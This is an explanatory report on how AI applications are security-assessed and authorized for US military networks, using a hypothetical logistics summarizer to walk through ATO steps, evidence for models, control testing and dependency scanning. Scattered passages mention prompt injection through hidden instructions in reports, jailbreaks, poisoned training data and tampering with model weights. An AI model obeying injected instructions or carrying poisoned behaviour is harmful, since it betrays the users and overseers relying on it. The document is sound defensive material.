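# Security assessment of AI components before connection to military networks

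## How an AI application is authorized to join a US military network

Software goes through a security assessment before it may run on a military network. When the software contains an artificial intelligence model, assessors and testers examine the ordinary code, the files that hold the model, the server that answers users' queries, and the routes by which data enters and leaves. They report to a senior official, who decides whether the organization can accept the remaining risk. A favourable decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO). The Department of Defense (DoD), which now also uses the name Department of War (DoW), requires a valid authorization before any of its systems begins operating.

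The American rules are the most fully published. Their core is Instruction 8510.01 (DoD, 2022), which sets out the Risk Management Framework, a single procedure for everything with digital capabilities, from office servers to weapons. A later tailoring guide (DoD, 2025) adapts the framework to AI. It offers advice and best practice, and leaves the military services and defence agencies some freedom in how they meet the underlying requirements.

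Suppose the staff of an Army logistics command read hundreds of maintenance reports a week, and a small team has built a web application that condenses each one to a page. The application uses an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, for anyone to download. The command can therefore run the model on servers it controls without sending its documents to the developer. The prototype works, but the team has no permission to connect it to anything.

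### The parts of the application

When a user pastes a forty-page inspection report into the application and asks for the recurring faults, the text goes to the inference server. This program keeps the model in memory, accepts queries at a network address (the inference endpoint) and returns the model's answers. The model's weights determine which text is likely to follow a given stretch of text. The command received the weights in a model file. Some file formats hold only numbers, while others can also carry code that runs when the server loads the file. The server depends on software libraries, many of them open source, to do the arithmetic, split the text into units that the model can process, and handle network traffic. These libraries have the same sorts of flaws as any other software.

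The application also has a retrieval store, a searchable collection of the command's older reports. When a user asks a question, the application finds related passages and gives them to the model with the question. It also has tools, which are functions the application runs when the model's output calls for them. One opens a file in the command's document library, and another saves a finished summary there. Logs record the queries and answers, so they accumulate copies of any sensitive text users paste in.

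Military assessors have dealt with servers, databases and logs for decades. A model's weights are less familiar, because nobody can review billions of numbers line by line as they would source code.

### Who does what

The system owner is responsible for the application throughout its life. In the example, the owner is the head of the command's information technology branch, who describes the system, identifies the information in it, chooses its protections, keeps the security plan up to date and assembles the documents for the final decision.

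A security control assessor checks whether the application's security protections are in place and work. The role belongs by default to the chief information security officer of the service or agency, who may formally delegate it. The assessor reports findings and makes recommendations but does not decide whether to authorize the application.

Cyber test teams attack the system with permission. An assessor confirms that the login control exists and works, while a test team tries to reach the maintenance reports without logging in. The DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 2026, requires continuous or periodic adversarial testing of running applications and the automated pipelines that build them. It still provides for separate, independent government tests that explore attack paths, even where automated tools supply much of the evidence.

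The authorizing official decides whether an AI application may join the network. Carnegie Mellon University (2023), following department policy, describes this official as someone with authority to assume formal responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. Only government personnel may hold the post. They must have expertise in the technology concerned, and they may delegate other tasks but not the decision. *Risk Management*, a checklist from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) for organizations preparing to use AI, includes a question about who this official is.

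Under the DoD instruction, authorizing officials should preferably come from the senior leadership of the organizations that own the mission, so that the person weighing security against operational need is accountable for both. This can create a conflict of interest, because the official who accepts the risk of the summarizer may also lead the staff who are asking for it. As a check, the chief information officer of the service or agency must review any system with a "High" or "Very High" risk level, and record agreement or disagreement, before the authorizing official issues the ATO.

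### The seven steps

The framework follows one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, and has seven steps. In Prepare, the command fills the roles, registers the system and identifies its information, while the authorizing official draws the authorization boundary, the line around everything a single authorization covers. In Categorize, the system owner rates the harm that would result if outsiders read, altered or cut off access to the information. In Select, the owner takes a baseline of controls, the required protections in the government's catalogue, and adjusts it to the system. In Implement, the team puts the controls in place and documents how. In Assess, the assessor determines whether they work. In Authorize, the authorizing official accepts or rejects the remaining risk. In Monitor, the command keeps checking the system, with a review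 at least once a year, until it retires the system.

The DoW's *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* (2025) presented a five-phase successor that relies on automation and continuous monitoring rather than the older framework's checklists and manual work. The older framework has not been fully replaced. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, was still describing its overhaul as under way in 2026, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*, and the DoW policy library still lists Instruction 8510.01.

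### Where the application may run

The sensitivity of the reports limits where the model can run. Suppose the command has no machines powerful enough for the model and plans to rent commercial cloud servers. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) grades cloud services by the data they may hold. Its security requirements guide, the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), defines these grades, called impact levels. There are four levels, and the numbering skips 1 and 3. According to Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security*, public data without security concerns needed no level 1, and the Defense Department merged level 3 into level 4.

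| Impact level | What the cloud service may hold | Usual network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or non-critical mission information | Public internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is subject to legal or policy restrictions | NIPRNet, the unclassified military network |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled unclassified information, mission-critical information and unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
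| 6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet, the secret network |
| Outside the scale | Top secret information | JWICS, the top secret network |

These networks are separate, and data crosses between them only through approved devices or services that filter it. Commercial clouds at the middle and upper levels connect to NIPRNet or SIPRNet through a boundary cloud access point, which Second Front, a software company, describes as a secure gateway. According to Coalfire's *DoD Cloud Computing Impact Level 6*, Level 6 also requires dedicated infrastructure at every physical location that holds the data.

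The maintenance reports are controlled unclassified information, so level 4 is the minimum. They also show which units have vehicles out of action. The command treats that as mission-critical and chooses level 5.

DISA has already examined the cloud service and issued a provisional authorization, so the command does not have to inspect the cloud company's data centres. As Microsoft explains to its government customers, this spares each agency a full approval process of its own. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* limits the company's level 5 approval to specific products and requires customers to use a particular configuration service and a paid support plan. The provisional authorization covers only the cloud service. The command's authorizing official can build on it, but must still issue an ATO for what the command runs there.

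### One authorization for the host, evidence for the model

The DoD tailoring guide divides an AI application into the model and the infrastructure layer that hosts it. The infrastructure layer consists of the hardware, operating system, services and containers (packages that bundle a program with the libraries it needs). Only this layer has an authorization boundary and needs an authorization to operate (ATO). The department classes the model as technology below the system level, like a single piece of hardware or software, and sends it through a route called Assess Only. In this route, assessors examine a component without giving it an authorization of its own.

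For the summarizer, two teams work in parallel. One prepares the servers, the retrieval store and the logs for authorization. The other gathers evidence about the model. This evidence covers where the command got the model, what is known about its training, what the scans found and how it performed in security tests. Where applicable, it also includes a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components. The evidence goes into the host's authorization package. The assessor reviews the whole package, and the authorizing official makes one decision.

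The division is practical because a set of weights has no user accounts, network ports or logs, and any protection it has comes from its host, which the guide compares to a security wrapper. The division also lets another command that wants the same model reuse the evidence, although that command's authorizing official still has to judge whether the evidence fits the new use.

Some parts of an AI application are hard to classify as either model or host. The guide describes a model as an algorithm and a data set, which suits a model that the department has trained itself better than a downloaded one, whose training data the command will probably never see. Tools are even harder to classify. The code that saves a summary to the document library belongs to the host, but the model's output determines when that code runs and what it writes. The same weights pose a modest risk in an application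 that can only return text and a larger one in an application that can change files. Evidence about the model alone does not show which kind of application the command is connecting, so the assessor has to consider the model and host together.

### Assessment and decision

The authorizing official, or a designated representative, first selects the assessor or team and decides how independent of the project they must be. The official then approves a written plan that sets how much effort the assessment will take. The DoD instruction encourages assessors to reuse earlier results and to automate as much as they can. For the summarizer, they can reuse DISA's findings on the cloud service and spend their time on what the command has added, checking each control through documents, interviews, scans and tests. The results make up the body of evidence.

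Suppose three problems turn up. A scan finds a critical flaw in one of the inference server's libraries. The test team discovers that every administrator can read the full text of users' reports in the logs. Nobody can obtain a complete account of the model's training data.

The command can deal with the library at once. For high or critical findings, the tailoring guide directs administrators to keep hardening the host and then has data scientists retest the model, since changes to the host may affect how it runs. Fixing the logs will take longer because it depends on a new logging service that is three months away. The system owner draws up a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which lists this and any other unfixed weakness with an owner and a date for each, and the authorizing official follows its progress. The POA&M makes someone responsible for the fix, but administrators can still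 read the reports until the new service arrives.

This process works less well for the missing record of the training data, because the command has no repair to schedule. If the official still wants to go ahead, the guide calls for a written justification in the POA&M noting the risk that cannot be removed.

The assessor's report then goes to the authorizing official along with the security plan and the POA&M. The official's written decision completes the package. It can take one of these forms:

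- an ATO, which lets the system run at the stated level of risk;
- an ATO with conditions, which lets it run within limits or on the promise of specific repairs;
- a denial, which keeps it off the network.

A system that needs to run temporarily for testing can also receive an interim authorization to test. If a team has skipped steps or has too little evidence, the guide allows only a limited authorization with conditions, and the gaps go into the plan of action and milestones (POA&M).

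Authorizing officials have no formula for turning findings into a decision. The department says in the guide that there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough for a model, so two officials with the same package could reasonably decide differently. For the summarizer, a cautious official might grant an ATO on the conditions that only the command's own staff use it, the tool that saves files stays off, and the logging repair is finished within ninety days. The official would not be vouching for the summaries, because authorizing officials are not responsible for a model's performance, though the guide calls for them to consider performance figures when judging the risk. An application with a valid ATO can still omit an important fault from a summary.

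Authorization often takes months, according to Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*. The Army opened Project Gatekeeper in October 2026 to shorten the wait. Vendors can use this automated pipeline to test their code against Army standards before they bid for a contract. The Army says it aims to give them faster feedback without lowering the requirements. Because authorizing officials may not delegate their decision, passing the pipeline's tests can support an authorization to operate (ATO) but cannot replace one.

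The authorizing official can downgrade or revoke an authorization to operate (ATO) whenever the risk changes. In practice, many staff have treated the ATO as the end of what Shery Thomas, an information technology officer at Navy Installations Command, called a "three-year approval process" in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for 'Machine-Speed' Defense*.

That habit matters more for AI than for most software, because the model is likely to change long before three years are up. If a better open-weight model appears six months later, the command will want it. Adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization under the guide. The team puts the new model through Assess Only and files the results, and the authorizing official decides whether the risk has changed enough to reconsider the authorization. This lets the command keep up with the field,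 but it also lets the command replace the component that most affects the application's behaviour without a new ATO, if the official judges that the risk is about the same.

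## What assessors must be shown, and how a control becomes a test

Suppose the security plan for the command's summarizer states that only two administrators can replace the model file. The plan records what the team intended, so an assessor still has to check whether the permissions are set that way and whether they stop everyone else from replacing the file.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the usual procedures for this work in Special Publication 800-53A, whose current edition dates from 2022. Pillitteri, its listed author, describes the procedures as customizable, so assessors can fit them to the system and to the risk its owners will tolerate.

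Assessors have three methods. They examine items such as policies and server settings. They interview the people who run or use the system. They also test, which NIST defines as exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

Another line in the plan says that the inference server checks the model file before loading it. The check uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. An assessor can examine the start-up script and find the line that calculates the hash. In an interview, the administrator may explain that a mismatch stops the server. For the test, the assessor changes one byte in a copy of the file and starts a spare server with it. The server might load the altered file anyway because the script records the mismatch but continues running. In that case,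 the protection does not work, even though the plan, the script and the administrator's answer all suggested that it did.

A test can show that exactly two accounts can replace the model file. The assessor still has to read staff records and talk to people to learn whether the account holders need that access, and whether they share a password with the rest of the office. The test result also holds only for the configuration tested, and a later edit to the start-up script could invalidate it.

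### The evidence for a model

The DoD tailoring guide spreads its requirements for the body of evidence on a model over several sections. The table below brings them together and applies them to the summarizer.

| Evidence | What the command could file | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition source | The developer's name, the download address, the licence and the hash of the file received | What the developer put into the weights |
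| Training background | The developer's published account of the training data and methods | Whether the account is complete or true |
| Software bill of materials (SBOM) | The libraries that load and run the model, with version numbers | How the model behaves |
| Scan results | Reports on the code, the libraries and the model file | Flaws the scanners cannot recognize |
| Test results | The attacks and tasks that testers tried, and how the model responded | Inputs that nobody tried |
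| Change records | Who altered or replaced the model, when, and with whose approval | Changes made outside the recorded process |

An AI system's origin alone can rule it out. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets military policy, bars the Department of Defense from using AI systems from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer, or from countries including China and Russia. The Secretary of Defense may grant waivers case by case, for instance for research or counterintelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

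Training background is the weakest item for a downloaded model. In the guide, the department reasons that authorizing officials can accept a model's risks if its development and training are open, because they can then understand what it does and how its makers hardened it. That works when the department trains the model. For a downloaded model, the logistics command can file only what the developer chose to publish, and its assessor has few ways to test the claims. The same item can therefore deserve much more trust in one package than in another, and an assessor who only checks that each document is present will miss the difference.

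### Fixing, retesting and accepting

The guide is stricter about high and critical scan findings. Either the team fixes them and retests the model, or the authorizing official must refuse the authorization or justify the remaining risk in the plan of action and milestones (POA&M). A clean scan cannot replace the retest. For example, the command might update a flawed library in the inference server, and the new version might cut off long documents sooner than the old one did. The next scan would come back clean, but the summarizer would skip the last ten pages of every inspection report without warning. Only a retest with long reports would reveal the fault.

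The rule suits ordinary software, where scanners attach a severity rating to each known flaw, but it is harder to apply to the model. If the test team finds that the summarizer obeys instructions hidden in a maintenance report, there will be no scanner rating or vendor patch for the problem. The assessor has to judge the severity, and the command will probably have to restrict what the application can do, since it cannot repair the weights.

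The guide also sets no pass mark for the package as a whole. The department concedes that no single set of criteria suits every model, so it tells data scientists to agree with the authorizing official on what each control gate must confirm. A control gate is a checkpoint a model must pass before moving to the next stage, such as from development to live use. The evidence should be good enough to support the official's "reasonable acceptance" of the protections and the remaining risk. Agreeing on criteria for each model lets a command require more of a model that can change files than of one that can only return text. But a package accepted by one command may lack a test that another command's official considers essential, which weakens the case for sharing packages.

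### Questions for the interview

MITRE, a non-profit organization that runs research centres for the US government, has tried to give assessors more definite guidance. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) argue that assessors trained on conventional systems may overlook threats specific to AI. NIST had not revised its control catalogue to cover AI when they wrote in April 2025. They used the existing catalogue so that assessment teams could keep their familiar procedures.

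The framework divides an application into four system elements: the environment (infrastructure, including networks, computing power and storage), the AI platform (the operating system and the application and AI software), the model, and the data used to train and tune the model. This is finer than the department's split between the model and the infrastructure layer, and it makes training data a separate element.

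For each threat, a table shows which controls matter for which element and what risk is likely to remain once they are in place. Across all the threats, the authors identify 100 controls that AI may affect, and an appendix gives interview questions for them with expected answers. The table below paraphrases six of the questions that concern the model. The last column, added here, gives a check that the command's assessor could run to confirm the answer.

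| Control | Question | Expected answer | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-3, content of audit records | What does the system log about access to models? | At least the time, the person and the action | Open the model file from a known account and look for the entry |
| CM-5, access restrictions for change | What is the process for changing systems that house models? | A description, including whether it is documented and requires approval | Attempt an unapproved change on a test copy |
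| SI-7, integrity | Which tools verify the models, and what happens after an unauthorized change? | The tools, what they monitor and the response | Alter a copy of the model file and watch for the response |
| SI-10, input validation | How does the team know that nobody has tampered with the models and weights? | Hashes or other ways to detect changes | Recalculate the hash and compare it with the developer's |
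| SR-2, supply chain plan | How does the organization stop changes to outside models from harming the system? | A review before changes reach live use | Pick the latest update and ask for its review |
| SR-3, supply chain controls | How does the organization track the model's chain of custody? | A description of the methods | Trace the running file back to its download |

These questions point assessors to the right places, and a few of the expected answers are substantive. One of the most detailed answers covers poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to corrupt the model. The organization should build a test set with answers established by people, compare the model's output with those answers, determine the severity and source of any deviation, and alert the security office.

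Most of the expected answers, though, are sentences with blanks in them. For chain of custody, the expected answer is that the organization maintains it by "[methods]". An assessor learns to ask about custody but not how to tell a good method from a bad one. An assessor who knows little about machine learning could accept a confident but empty reply.

Some questions also don't test the control they are listed under. AC-7 concerns unsuccessful logon attempts, but its questions cover simultaneous sessions, inactivity and impersonation, and none covers how many failed attempts lock an account. CM-14 concerns signed components, which carry a cryptographic mark showing who issued them, but its question is about how the team installs patches and doesn't mention signatures. An assessor who used only the appendix could record both controls as satisfied without checking either.

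A military assessor would have to adapt MITRE's paper, because several of its examples involve federal tax information or forms sent to the Internal Revenue Service. MITRE also states that the paper is not an official government position. The paper is most useful as a starting point for planning an assessment, and the assessor would need the control text and a test to cover what its questions leave out.

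### Least privilege, from control text to repair

Control AC-6, least privilege, can serve as an example. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces the text, which limits users, and programs acting on their behalf, to the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". The text does not mention AI, so the assessor must first decide what the control requires of the summarizer. A sensible reading is that only people and programs whose job is to install models may write to the folder that holds the weights.

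Kressel and colleagues link AC-6 to a threat they call "loss of models", in which an attacker destroys or corrupts a model. They apply the control to all four system elements and stress write access, the ability to change a file. For the model element, they ask what permissions each role has and whether any role has more than it needs. The expected answer lists each group's permissions and states whether users have only the access their duties require.

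The findings in the rest of this example are invented. The security plan names two model administrators, and the team leader gives the same two names in the interview. The assessor then obtains the permission list from the storage service. That list also includes a developers' group and the inference server's account. The server needs to read the weights when it starts, but it does not need to change them.

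For the test, the assessor uses a copy of the system with a harmless file in place of the model. The expected result is that the two administrators can overwrite the file and everyone else gets an error. Ordinary users and developers get an error, but the inference server's account overwrites the file.

This is serious because the inference server handles text from every user. An attacker who exploited a flaw in it could use its account to replace the weights. The altered model would load at the next restart and respond to users across the command. The assessor records that AC-6 is not satisfied, attaches the test log, and notes that the security plan is wrong.

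The server keeps temporary files in the same folder and will not start unless it can write there. Removing the permission should itself take minutes, but the team first needs time to move those files, so the weakness goes into the POA&M.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | The inference server's account can overwrite the model file |
| Control | AC-6, least privilege |
| Risk | High: an attacker who takes over the server could replace the model for all users |
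| Protection until repair | Compare the file's hash at each start with a value the server cannot change, and send an alert whenever anyone writes to the file |
| Repair | Move the temporary files and make the model folder read-only for the server |
| Owner and date | Lead engineer, 30 days |
| Proof of repair | Repeat the overwrite attempts, then rerun the summarization tests |

The last line matters most for the assessor. The entry can be closed only when the same attempt fails where it previously succeeded. A changed setting is not enough, because the original plan also described the right setting.

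Even then, the result covers one file and a handful of accounts. Someone who can edit the server's configuration could direct it to a different model without touching the original. Someone who can grant permissions could restore the one the team has just removed. A careful assessor would try these routes too. The two administrators still have access, and Kressel and colleagues warn that access controls do not remove the risk from insiders and that tampering could go unnoticed. Another control in the DoD guide, CM-5(4), would help by requiring two people to approve a change.

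### When the model changes

If the command fixes the permissions, receives its authorization, and then wants to install a newer model, that model has to go through Assess Only. The authorizing official decides whether the application needs a new authorization, but the guide gives no measure of how large a change in risk would require one.

Some of the earlier evidence still applies. The AC-6 result holds if the accounts and the folder stay the same. But the scan of the old model file and the tests of the old model's resistance to malicious instructions do not apply to the new model. If the new model needs a newer inference server, the team must also scan the host again.

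The version number is a poor guide to the size of the risk. A developer might release a new version with a small correction that hardly affects the summarizer, whereas the command might train its existing model further on its own maintenance reports. Kressel and colleagues argue that once a model has changed after exposure to sensitive information, the organization must assume that the model now contains that information and that someone may be able to extract it with the right queries. The weights would then need the same protection as the reports. Another command could no longer borrow the weights freely, and the authorizing official might have to reconsider the system's security category.

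Risk can also rise when the weights do not change. If the team turns on the tool that saves files to the document library, the same model can do more damage, but the guide's rule about new models would not trigger a reassessment. An official who relied on that rule would not learn of the change, though the annual review might catch it months later.

The official depends on the cybersecurity team to report what has changed, so it would be sensible for the authorization to specify which changes need the official's decision. The command could let the team install corrected versions from the same developer once they pass an agreed set of tests, but require the official's decision before anyone adds a tool, changes supplier or trains the model on internal data. This would extend an existing practice, since the guide already expects organizations to define the conditions for retraining a model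 before they put it into use.

Such decisions are likely to become more frequent. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* cites a January 9, 2026 memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set an "AI Model Parity" requirement, intended to get the latest models to the department within 30 days of their public release. A command that kept that pace could replace its model several times between annual reviews. It would need tests that it can rerun quickly and an official who has decided beforehand which results would stop a release.

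### From guidance to law

The department's guidance has become more specific. The first version of the tailoring guide, issued in July 2024, lacked a list of controls for assessing models through Assess Only. The 2025 version added one, which its revision history describes as the most significant change. Assessors now have tables that list controls for each stage of an AI system's life and mark whether each control concerns the infrastructure layer, the model or both. Separate tables describe the threats at each stage, such as poisoned training data, but give only general advice against them and do not link individual threats to specific controls.

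This is an improvement for an assessor who does not know where to begin, but it only partly answers the complaint that the guidance was vague. The tables name controls without describing a satisfactory result, and organizations choose which controls to apply. Some entries are also hard to interpret. For example, the column for models includes user logout and acceptance of government identity cards, although a file of weights has no login. The assessor has to work out that these controls apply to the software around the model.

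U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) has since required the department to develop and implement a binding cybersecurity policy for all its AI systems by mid-June 2026, 180 days after December 18, 2025. The policy must cover malicious code in stored models, tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, model theft, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, which the current guide covers least. The same section required a report to Congress by August 31, 2026 on how well the department's existing practices work and where they fall short.

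*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to change its purchasing rules so that contractors must follow it. The framework must cover model weights, source code, training data and evaluation software, with the strictest requirements for the most capable systems. The department must also weigh the framework's security benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

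Section 1513 would probably help the logistics command less than it appears to. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department. It could cover the company that rents out the cloud servers, but probably not a developer that posts free weights online without such an agreement. The command would then still lack a full account of the training data.

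Section 1533 also creates a team to write a standard framework for assessing models across the department. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives June 2026 as the deadline for setting up the team. According to the Congressional Research Service, the framework is to include performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements. Assessors could therefore receive instructions on the same model from three sources, and the value of the new rules will depend partly on whether those instructions are consistent.

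It is unclear whether the department has met these deadlines. The section 1512 report was still outstanding about three weeks before the August deadline, according to the Washington Examiner commentary *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. An earlier Washington Examiner commentary, *Binders won't stop bullets*, noted that the mid-June deadline for a status report on section 1513 had passed, but did not establish whether Congress had received one. The act requires the department to send these reports to congressional committees but does not require it to publish them.

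Congress wants the framework for contractors to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the Pentagon uses to check its contractors' security. But on July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of the certification, which was due to start in November, and began a review to reduce the burden of compliance.

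## Scanning the software that the model depends on

The logistics command's team wrote only a small part of the summarizer. Most of its code comes from the inference server, the Python libraries that the server uses, and the operating system files that those libraries need. The team packs all of this into a container image, the stored bundle that a server uses to start a container. A dependency scan checks whether anyone has reported a flaw in the third-party software.

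### How a dependency scan works

The scanner first unpacks the image. An image consists of layers, each holding the files that one build step added or changed. The scanner stacks the layers to rebuild the file system that the running application would use.

The scanner then lists the packages. Linux keeps a register of installed system packages, and Python leaves a small folder beside each library with its name and version. The scanner relies mostly on these records and does not analyze the code itself.

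Next, it compares each name and version with databases of CVEs, which are publicly catalogued and numbered vulnerabilities. Suppose the team has put LiteLLM in front of the inference server. Many organizations run this open-source gateway themselves to reach several companies' models through one interface (Cornelißen, 2026, *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*). One of its flaws, CVE-2026-42208, is in the code that checks users' access keys, where an attacker could insert database queries. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* lists versions 1.81.16 through 1.83.6 as affected and 1.83.7 as the first fixed version. The scanner therefore reports a match if the image contains version 1.83.2 but not if it contains 1.83.7. Either way, the scanner has not attacked the gateway or checked whether the command uses the key check.

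Finally, the scanner attaches a severity rating from the database, usually a score from 0 to 10, with 7 and above counting as high and 9 and above as critical. The rater scores the flaw in general, without knowing about the summarizer. The department's rules on fixing or justifying findings apply to high and critical ones, so this score can delay the summarizer's authorization.

### Why machine-learning software is hard to scan

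Container images for serving language models are often several gigabytes in size. They contain large mathematical libraries for graphics processors (GPUs), and developers often leave compilers and other build tools inside. Each extra package adds findings to the scan, many of them about software that the application never runs.

Much machine-learning software is distributed as machine code, and a Python package may include its own compiled copy of another library, such as an image decoder. Python's records give the version of the package but not of the decoder inside it, so the scanner may miss a well-known flaw in the decoder. Some tools try to recognize such copies from patterns in the machine code, but they also miss some. It is safer to ask the supplier for a list of what went into the build.

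The GPU driver usually sits on the host machine, outside the image, so a scan of the image misses it and the host has to be scanned as well. On a rented cloud server, the command must first find out whether it or the cloud company is responsible for the driver.

Releases also come quickly. LiteLLM went from version 1.82 in March 2026 to 1.107 in October, an average of almost one minor version a week. At that pace, a team that needs one security fix may have to accept months of other changes with it and then retest the summaries.

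Some software is not in the image when the scanner reads it. For example, a start-up script may install the newest version of a library, or a framework may download a component the first time a user uploads a PDF. An assessor can test for this by starting the container without outside network access and recording what it tries to download. The team can then add those packages to the image and scan it again. Model files may also contain code, which needs a different kind of scanner.

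### Other checks that people call scans

According to the DoD tailoring guide, the CDAO uses one tool to scan code, another to look for vulnerabilities in the development environment, and endpoint scans on machines in live use. It checks configurations separately. When applied to the summarizer, these checks differ as follows.

| Check | What the tool reads | A problem it could find | A problem it could miss |
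|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency scan | Package names and versions in the image | A gateway version with a published flaw | A mistake in the team's own code |
| Static code analysis | Source code, without running it | A line that builds a database command from a user's text | A flaw in a library supplied only as machine code |
| STIG check | Settings | A server that accepts outdated encryption | A flaw in a correctly configured program |
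| Endpoint scan | A live machine and its running services | An outdated GPU driver | A package inside a container that the tool cannot open |

A Security Technical Implementation Guide (STIG) is a list of required settings for a product or a type of technology, with instructions for checking and correcting each one. The tailoring guide lists the STIGs for application security and development, application services, the High Availability Proxy (a program that spreads traffic over several servers) and the relevant operating system. A CDAO tool for moving models into operation follows these STIGs, and the department leaves each organization to apply those that suit its system. For models in containers, the tailoring guide also lists a security requirements guide for container platforms. None of these titles mentions inference servers, so the assessor has to decide which general application rules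 fit them.

After the summarizer goes live, US Cyber Command orders require scans of the machines it runs on, using the Assured Compliance Assessment Solution or whichever endpoint tool has replaced it. The guide also calls for new vulnerability and code scans whenever a team adds a model. The department offers AI-specific scanning tools through an online catalogue but warns that they do not yet replace endpoint scans.

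Static analysis may soon improve. According to Mitchell, the Army plans to add frontier AI models to the security testing in Project Gatekeeper. These models could look for flaws in a vendor's code that version matching cannot find because the flaws have no CVE number yet.

### Bills of materials for software and for models

The team can save the scanner's package list as a software bill of materials (SBOM). Under the DoW instruction of September 2026, an SBOM should also show how the components depend on one another, and be complete or state where it is not. It must include transitive dependencies, the packages that the team's chosen packages need, because a team can end up running LiteLLM without choosing it if another library depends on it.

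An SBOM is most useful after the assessment. When somebody publishes a new CVE, the command can search its stored SBOMs and find within minutes which applications contain the vulnerable version.

But an SBOM built from Python's records misses the same compiled libraries as the scan. It also leaves out settings and does not show whether the application ever calls a component. Without hashes, it cannot help an assessor tell a genuine copy of a package from an altered one. Even an SBOM that lists all the software may contain nothing about the model's weights.

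A bill of materials for a model fills that last gap. It typically records:

- the weights, with their version and a hash of each file;
- the base model, if the developer made this one by training an existing model further;
- the datasets used for training and testing, with their sources and versions.

Two widely used SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for this information. If researchers discover poisoned data in the training set of a popular open-weight model, a command running a descendant of that model under a different name would see the connection in the base-model field. The hashes are easy to check, but for a downloaded model the accurate entry under datasets may be "not disclosed".

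The department has not settled on a name or scope for this document. A glossary on Code.mil lists a "Machine Learning Bill of Materials" beside the SBOM, but the instruction uses no such term. The instruction requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software" and to file this record with the evidence, much like an SBOM. Read literally, this wording covers the coding assistant that helped write the summarizer but not the model that produces its summaries. However, the stated purpose is to trace "AI-driven components", which suggests a broader reading, so a cautious team would record both models.

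### Sorting several hundred findings

The numbers in this example are invented. A scan of the summarizer's image produces 412 findings: 9 critical, 58 high, 201 medium and 144 low.

| Step | What the team does | Findings left to deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Sends 345 medium and low findings to routine patching | 67 |
| Reach | Removes unused packages with 33 findings, and sets aside 8 in code that the application never calls | 26 |
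| Fixes | Installs corrected versions for 23 findings | 3 |

Sorting findings by severity is quick but crude. The PDF parser opens every report that users upload, so a medium-severity flaw there may be more dangerous than a high-severity one in a tool that only administrators can run. An experienced assessor would check which medium-severity findings affect components that handle text from outside before deferring any of them.

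Determining whether the summarizer can reach the vulnerable code takes more work. The team finds a compiler and a notebook program for data analysis in the image and deletes both. Deleting them is better than arguing that nobody uses them, because the next scan can confirm that they are gone. The eight findings set aside are harder to judge because they concern functions in libraries that the summarizer needs. The team has to trace the summarizer's code to show that nothing calls those functions. In Python, which function to call can be determined while the program runs, so the trace may be wrong. A new feature could also make one of the functions reachable later.

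The team then rebuilds the image, scans it again and retests the summaries. The new scan should show eleven high or critical findings. A twelfth would mean that one of the updates had introduced a new flaw.

The tailoring guide makes no exception for code that an attacker cannot reach, so the eight findings still need a justification in the POA&M. The command can reasonably group them, which leaves four entries.

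| POA&M entry | Why it remains open | Protection for now | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaw in the PDF parser | No corrected version exists | Open each file in a separate container without network access | Replace the parser if no fix arrives in 30 days |
| High flaw in a GPU library | The corrected version crashes the inference server | Limit the size of each query | Update both within 60 days |
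| High flaw in a compression library | The Linux supplier has not issued a fix | Reject compressed uploads | Check for a fix each week |
| Eight findings in functions that the application does not call | The libraries are needed for other functions | Run an automated test that fails if the code starts calling them | Review at every release |

### When an attacker takes over a trusted package

Version matching detects only problems that someone has already reported. When an attacker adds malicious code to a trusted package, the database has no entry to match, and the package may look safer because its version is the latest. Attackers did this to LiteLLM twice in 2026.

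The March attack came through Trivy, a security scanner from the company Aqua, which a group called TeamPCP compromised on March 19, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, LiteLLM's build pipeline automatically downloaded the newest version of Trivy, and the malicious copy stole the pipeline's credentials. The attackers used those credentials to publish two false releases of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public store from which most Python developers install libraries. Code in these releases stole cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers, among other things, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog.

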